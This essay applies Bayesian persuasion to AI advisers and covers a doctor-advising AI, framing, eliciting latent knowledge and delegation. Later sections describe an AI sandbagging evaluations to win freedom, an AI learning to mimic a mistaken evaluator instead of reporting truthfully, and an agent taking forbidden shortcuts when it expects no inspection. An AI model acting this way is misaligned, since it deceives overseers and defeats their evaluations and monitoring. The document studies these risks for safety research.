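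Wolczynski and colleagues propose that an AI learn how likely each expert is to be right, and how likely to accept contrary advice, given the expert's confidence and the AI's. The AI then advises only when the expected improvement outweighs the burden of the advice. In their tests, such advisers added more value than conventional ones and did not leave experts worse off. These tests combined real data with simulated responses to advice, so they do not show how experts would react to an adviser that often withholds it. The fact-checking experiment tested real people and gives the approach some support, since withholding the AI's estimate in uncertain cases did no detectable harm.

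A rational doctor would also draw conclusions from silence, just as guessers should from a blank message. If the AI speaks only when it disagrees with her, she can infer from its silence that it probably agrees. Letting an AI withhold advice therefore protects her only if whoever decides when it speaks shares her goal. The treatment-seeking AI, for example, could stay silent whenever she was about to treat a healthy patient.

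### Wording that changes beliefs

In the models so far, an adviser influences people only through what its recommendations reveal about the state. But wording can change what a person believes even if the adviser would have used the same words in every state. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds this effect, called *framing*, to Bayesian persuasion. The adviser chooses its wording before it sees the state, and the wording gives the decision maker a new prior. She then updates that prior by Bayes' rule when she hears the recommendation.

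In the doctor's case, 30 patients in 100 are sick. Suppose the AI introduces every report with a vivid account of missed illness, which raises the doctor's estimate of how many patients are sick. The table shows what happens if the AI then chooses the best recommendation rule for her new belief.

| Share of patients she believes are sick | Patients treated | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 70 |
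| 35% | 68 | 62 |
| 40% | 77 | 53 |
| 45% | 87 | 43 |
| 50% | 100 | 30 |

In every row, the AI's recommendations satisfy the obedience constraint as she would calculate it. The constraint fails to protect her, as it would with any mistaken prior, but here the adviser causes the mistake. She would regain the protection if she used a reliable figure from another source for how many such patients need treatment.

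An adviser that controls only the wording can fail because of a small error. If the AI's rule is the best one for a belief of 40%, and its wording raises her belief only to 39%, she ignores "treat" and nobody receives treatment. If it can also adjust the rule to a belief of 39%, it still gets about 75 treatments. Dütting and colleagues prove that, in general, small errors in predicting the effect of wording can greatly reduce what the adviser achieves when the recommendation rule is fixed, but not when the adviser chooses the rule and the wording together. Finding even an approximately best belief to induce is NP-hard when the rule is fixed, while a considerably faster approximation exists when the adviser chooses both. A chatbot that writes its own explanations and also chooses its recommendations has the easier problem.

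Two studies leave open how much wording alone influences real people. Dütting and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 in a case study of clothing advertisements, with language models standing in for consumers. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues involved real shoppers, but its results combine the effect of wording with any help the chatbot gave in finding a suitable book. To separate these effects, researchers could keep the recommendation rule the same, vary only the wording, and ask people for their probability estimates before they choose.

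## When does the advice model fit an AI system, and when does it not?

The advice model fits best when a person makes a single decision among known possibilities and can learn how her adviser behaves. An AI system that reads hospital scans nearly meets these conditions. Other models better describe an agent that works for hours and occasionally asks for approval.

### What the model assumes

The treatment-seeking AI recommends treatment for only 60 of 100 patients because the doctor makes the final choice. If the hospital let the AI order treatment itself, it would treat all 100, though only 30 need it. The obedience constraint limits an AI only because the person can refuse, so a doctor who approves every order without reading it also loses this protection.

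Bayes' rule requires a complete list of possible states. If the doctor has never heard of a condition, she in effect gives it a probability of zero, and no message can raise that probability. She also has no value for u(a, ω), her payoff from treating a patient who has the condition, so her obedience constraint leaves out any harm the treatment would do to such a patient.

The model also assumes that both sides have the same prior. Earlier examples showed that a mistaken prior can hurt the doctor, and that an AI that overestimates her prior may get nobody treated. An adviser that is unsure of her prior should therefore exaggerate less. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Information Design*, build this caution into a learning algorithm. The algorithm estimates the adviser's payoffs optimistically, so that it tries new rules, but allows for errors in its estimate of the prior,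 so that people keep following its advice. Bergemann and colleagues let the designer and the AI disagree about how likely each state is, but the two must still agree on which states are possible.

The commitment question discussed earlier is whether users can learn a deployed model's rule. Even if they can, what they learn goes out of date if the adviser's goals change. Bergemann and colleagues note that an AI's preferences can depend on its instructions and that it may acquire new preferences from its context. A doctor who has found that the AI's "treat" recommendation is right three times in four can rely on that figure much less after the vendor rewrites the AI's instructions.

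The basic model also treats each decision as the only one. Someone who will need the adviser again may follow a recommendation she would otherwise reject.

### Three systems compared

The entries below are judgements about typical systems.

| Assumption | Scan reader in a hospital | Shopping assistant with a seller's interest | Agent on a long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person makes the final choice | usually | yes, unless she lets it pay | only when it asks |
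| The possible states can be listed | mostly | mostly, but she may not know which features matter | no |
| Both sides share a prior | roughly, if the hospital knows its local rates | doubtful | doubtful for unfamiliar tasks |
| The person can learn the rule | yes, if the hospital tests a fixed version | rarely | partly, from past work |
| The adviser's goals are stable | between updates | may change with sponsorship | may change with instructions |
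| The decision is made once | roughly, for each scan | often | no |
| Models that fit best | Bayesian persuasion, with delegation for scans the AI clears alone | cheap talk and verifiable disclosure | delegation and Markov persuasion |

Even in hospitals, a person no longer makes every decision. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, reports that the Berlin company Vara has EU clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. According to Vara, at least one radiologist still reads every other examination, and a monitoring system returns a site to full reading by radiologists if performance signals move outside set limits. Any rollout depends on national guidelines.

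An American product that drafts reports on chest X-rays leaves more to the doctor. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the US Food and Drug Administration had given the software a Breakthrough Device Designation, which is meant to speed up development and review. The clinician keeps final approval, but Aidoc acknowledges that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, is a known risk of such tools.

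When Vara's software clears a mammogram, no doctor decides whether to follow a recommendation, so the obedience constraint does not apply. Instead, the patient's protection comes from a limit on the software, which can report a normal result or pass the case to a radiologist but cannot diagnose cancer by itself. If it wrongly clears a scan, the mistake may not be found until the patient develops symptoms or attends her next screening.

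A shopper can make the final choice and still leave much of the decision to the assistant. In the 2026 e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, every participant chose a book, but far more chose a sponsored one when using a persuasive chatbot than when using a search page.

A person who supervises an AI agent on a long task sets its permissions and answers its requests, but between requests the agent makes many choices that she never sees. The advice model describes only the requests, so the other choices require a model in which the AI itself acts.

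### Can designers simply penalise withholding?

People disagree about whether Bayesian persuasion is useful for AI alignment. Supporters point out that an adviser reveals everything if its payoff graph is convex in the decision maker's beliefs, like the V in the doctor's problem, and nothing if the graph is concave. A developer who could shape an AI's payoff might therefore be able to make the AI informative and limit the risk that it manipulates people.

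Sceptics argue that a developer who can choose the AI's reward does not need persuasion theory, because she can ask the AI what the state is and penalise it heavily if it won't say. They think the hard part is getting a truthful answer, and that the theory avoids this problem by assuming an adviser that can withhold the truth but not lie.

The sceptics are right about cases where someone later learns the state, because a scoring rule can then reward accuracy directly. But if nobody can check the state, a penalty for withholding information achieves little. Suppose a hospital penalises its AI for silence but cannot find out which patients are sick. The treatment-seeking AI avoids the penalty by reporting that all 100 are sick, and the hospital cannot penalise the false reports because it does not know which ones are false.

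The sceptics' description of persuasion theory is only partly right. Commitment requires the AI only to follow a known rule, and that rule can produce bad advice. In the doctor's problem, for example, the AI recommends treatment for 30 healthy patients.

The proposal to give the AI a convex payoff has a different weakness. An AI with the V-shaped payoff gains whenever the doctor becomes more certain, even if what she believes is false. This does no harm if she updates by Bayes' rule and knows how the AI chooses its recommendations, because her beliefs are then right on average. But if the AI can make her certain through vivid wording or flattery, the same payoff encourages it to do so.

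Neither side has a good way to handle states that nobody has thought of. An engineer can ask a coding agent whether a patch passes its tests and whether it exposes passwords, and penalise it for refusing to answer, but she can't ask about a kind of security flaw she has never heard of. She could ask for "everything relevant", but she would have no list to check the answer against.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

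In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises their contrast between two ways a trained AI might answer questions. A *direct translator* reports what the AI represents as true, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence she can see.

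Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, show why rewards may fail to produce the direct translator. Suppose a panel of doctors labels 100 scans to train an AI, but mislabels five because it always misses one kind of tumour. An AI that reads every scan correctly and reports honestly is rewarded for 95 scans, while an AI that predicts the panel's labels is rewarded for all 100. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal for the training reward simulates the evaluator.

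If the panel labels all 100 scans correctly, both AIs earn the full reward, so the reward does not favour the honest one. Their answers differ only later, on scans the panel would mislabel. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside the training cases, a training method that does not favour one equally capable agent over another may produce the simulator.

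The second theorem shows that dishonesty is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. It applies to methods that depend only on how the AI behaves. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might get further with interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. But the theorems still count against the proposal to penalise withholding, because any penalty has to depend on something the developer can observe.

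*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a way to draw out more of what a model knows. During training, the developer uses evaluators of varying quality and tells the model how good each one is. At deployment, the developer tells the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The method depends on the model extending the pattern correctly beyond the best evaluator in its training, which the developer cannot check with training feedback.

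Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. In one of their examples, a drone's operator receives all the data from its laser distance sensor but cannot interpret them, while the drone's AI can infer the size and shape of nearby objects. The operator still knows what an object is. The problem gets harder when the AI uses variables that people don't share. If an AI rejects a patch because of a pattern that matches no human concept, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to the engineer's questions. She cannot use persuasion theory in this case, because she has to know her payoff in each state to tell whether advice is worth following.

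### Evidence that cannot be faked

An adviser that can prove what it knows needs neither commitment nor a good reputation. Suppose the treatment-seeking AI can attach a laboratory report for every sick patient, proving that the patient is sick, and cannot forge one. If it attaches no report, the doctor concludes that the patient is healthy. She treats only the 30 sick patients, so she makes the right decision for all 100.

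The argument also holds when the state can take many values. Suppose a laptop's battery lasts 4, 6, 8 or 10 hours, each equally likely. A shopping assistant knows the actual battery life and can either show the customer a certified test result or say nothing. The longer she expects the battery to last, the more likely she is to buy, and the assistant's only goal is to make a sale.

1. If the assistant never showed the test, she would expect 7 hours. It would therefore gain by showing a result of 8 or 10.
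2. She would then take silence to mean 4 or 6 hours, an average of 5, so the assistant would gain by showing a 6 as well.
3. After that, silence can mean only 4 hours.

The assistant's attempts to hide bad results therefore *unravel*, and the customer always learns the truth. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. The experiment by Fréchette and colleagues supports it, because advisers with little commitment revealed almost everything when they could not misstate the ball's colour.

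Unravelling stops early if the assistant might be silent because it has nothing to show. Suppose it has a test result only half the time, and the customer cannot tell when. If it shows nothing, she expects about 6.3 hours, so it hides results of 4 and 6 and shows 8 and 10. A rule that every laptop on sale must have a published test would let her rule out a missing result as the reason for silence.

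The customer also has to know what evidence to expect. If she has never heard that some batteries wear out within a year, she will draw no conclusion when the assistant leaves out the wear test. She must also be able to understand the evidence, so a raw scan is less useful to a non-specialist than a laboratory report.

### Letting the AI act within limits

When an AI acts for itself, its designer has to decide what it may do. In economic models of *delegation*, the designer chooses a set of permitted actions and lets the AI pick one. The cap on the insurance chatbot's purchases and the limits on Vara's software are both examples.

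Bergemann and colleagues study how to set such limits when an AI may *sandbag*, or pretend in an evaluation to be less capable than it is. As before, an AI can hide an ability but cannot fake one. If more capable systems are less biased, the designer can give more freedom to systems that demonstrate more ability. The extra freedom gives capable systems a reason to show their ability, and less capable systems cannot imitate them, so the designer does as well as if she knew each system's ability and bias.

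If more capable systems are more biased, the designer wants to limit them more tightly. But a capable system could then win more freedom by failing the evaluation on purpose. The designer therefore does best to offer every system the same set of permitted actions, and the evaluation does not help her choose that set. Many AI companies base an AI's permissions on evaluations, so it matters a great deal whether their more capable systems are more biased.

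A designer who cannot watch every step an AI takes might have a weaker AI monitor it. In another example from Bergemann and colleagues, the monitor knows the acting AI's bias but not the state, and may be biased itself. The designer chooses a set of reward schedules, and the monitor picks one. Bergemann and colleagues construct a set from which the monitor always picks a schedule that makes the acting AI do exactly what the designer wants, whatever the two biases are. Like the other reward schemes, this depends on both systems responding to rewards as the model assumes.

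### A series of decisions

*Markov persuasion* models extend the advice model to a series of decisions. At each step, both sides see the current situation, and the adviser also sees private information and recommends an action. The action taken then influences the next situation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues introduced the model for an adviser facing a stream of people who each care only about their current decision. One of their examples is a ride-hailing platform that knows where passengers are waiting and advises freelance drivers, whom it cannot order to go anywhere. The usual obedience constraint applies to each driver, but the platform plans ahead and may recommend a trip because of where it will leave the driver afterwards.

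*Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) studies a person who also plans ahead. If she disregards a recommendation, the adviser stops advising her. This threat gives the adviser more influence.

Suppose the treatment-seeking AI advises the doctor on two patients in turn, each with a 30% chance of being sick. The AI earns 2 if she treats the first and 1 if she treats the second. It promises to be completely honest about the second patient if she follows a recommendation to treat the first, and to say nothing more if she refuses. Honest advice raises her chance of being right about the second patient from 70% to 100%, so she is willing to treat the first if his chance of being sick is at least 35%, instead of the usual 50%. The table gives the averages for 100 such pairs.

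| AI's plan | First patients treated | Second patients treated | AI's payoff | Doctor right, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat each decision separately | 60 | 60 | 180 | 140 |
| Be honest about every second patient | 86 | 30 | 201 | 144 |
| Be honest about the second only after recommending treatment for the first | 86 | 34 | 206 | 140 |

The last plan is the best of the three for the AI, and it leaves the doctor no better off than she would be without advice. The plan depends on history because the AI is honest about the second patient only if it owes the doctor something from the first. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that such plans can be strictly better for an adviser than any plan based only on the current situation and what the adviser privately sees.

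The number of possible histories grows very quickly, but the adviser needs to track only one extra number, the future payoff it has promised. A fast algorithm can then find a plan that is as good for the adviser as the best one, provided the person will follow advice that is very slightly worse for her than the alternative. If the adviser has to ignore history, even approximating the best plan is NP-hard.

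It makes sense for the doctor to treat a first patient who is probably healthy because of the advice she expects later. An analyst who saw only that decision would conclude that she trusts the AI too much. The plan works only if something binds the AI to give the advice it promised, because once she has treated the first patient, the AI would gain by exaggerating about the second.

The doctor may be able to make demands of her own. *Information Bargaining* (2025) treats persuasion as a kind of bargaining in which both sides can commit. For example, a hospital might refuse to use any AI unless at least 90% of its treatment recommendations were right. Out of every 100 patients, the AI could then recommend treatment for the 30 sick ones and only about 3 healthy ones. It would accept, because 33 treatments are better than none. This works only if the hospital can check the rate and is willing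 to give up a useful system.

These models still assume that both sides see the current situation. An engineer who reads only an agent's summaries may not know how far the task has progressed or what the agent has already changed. *Information Bargaining* also describes *Markov signalling games*, which are closer to the engineer's position because only the adviser sees the situation.

### When the AI receives the advice

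Some researchers reverse the roles and make the AI the decision maker. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion*, trained small language models to advise larger ones on maths and programming problems. For each problem, another model produced seven pieces of information, each stressing a different aspect of the solution. The small model used these to send a signal to the larger model, which then answered. With GPT-2 as the adviser, results improved by an average of 16.1% in maths and 13.7% in programming.

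The experiment shows that a weak model can give useful hints to a stronger one. It provides much less evidence that the stronger model behaves like the decision maker in the theory, who knows the adviser's rule, shares the adviser's prior and updates by Bayes' rule.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, suggest that people could also choose what information an AI agent receives, so that it does what they want while still pursuing its own goal. For example, with the doctor's numbers, suppose an agent takes forbidden shortcuts unless it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that someone will inspect its work, and its company can inspect only 30 tasks in 100. Without warnings, the agent takes shortcuts on every task. If the company gives a warning on the 30 tasks it will inspect and on 30 it won't, each task with a warning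 has a 50% chance of inspection, so the agent follows the rules on those 60 tasks.

The obedience constraint now applies to the agent, and the company faces the same limits as the treatment-seeking AI. If the company sent more than 60 warnings, the agent would ignore them all. If the agent could recognise some inspections, it would have private evidence, and the warnings might have less effect. If the company could decide task by task whether to send a warning, it would have a reason to send one every time, and the agent would learn nothing from them.
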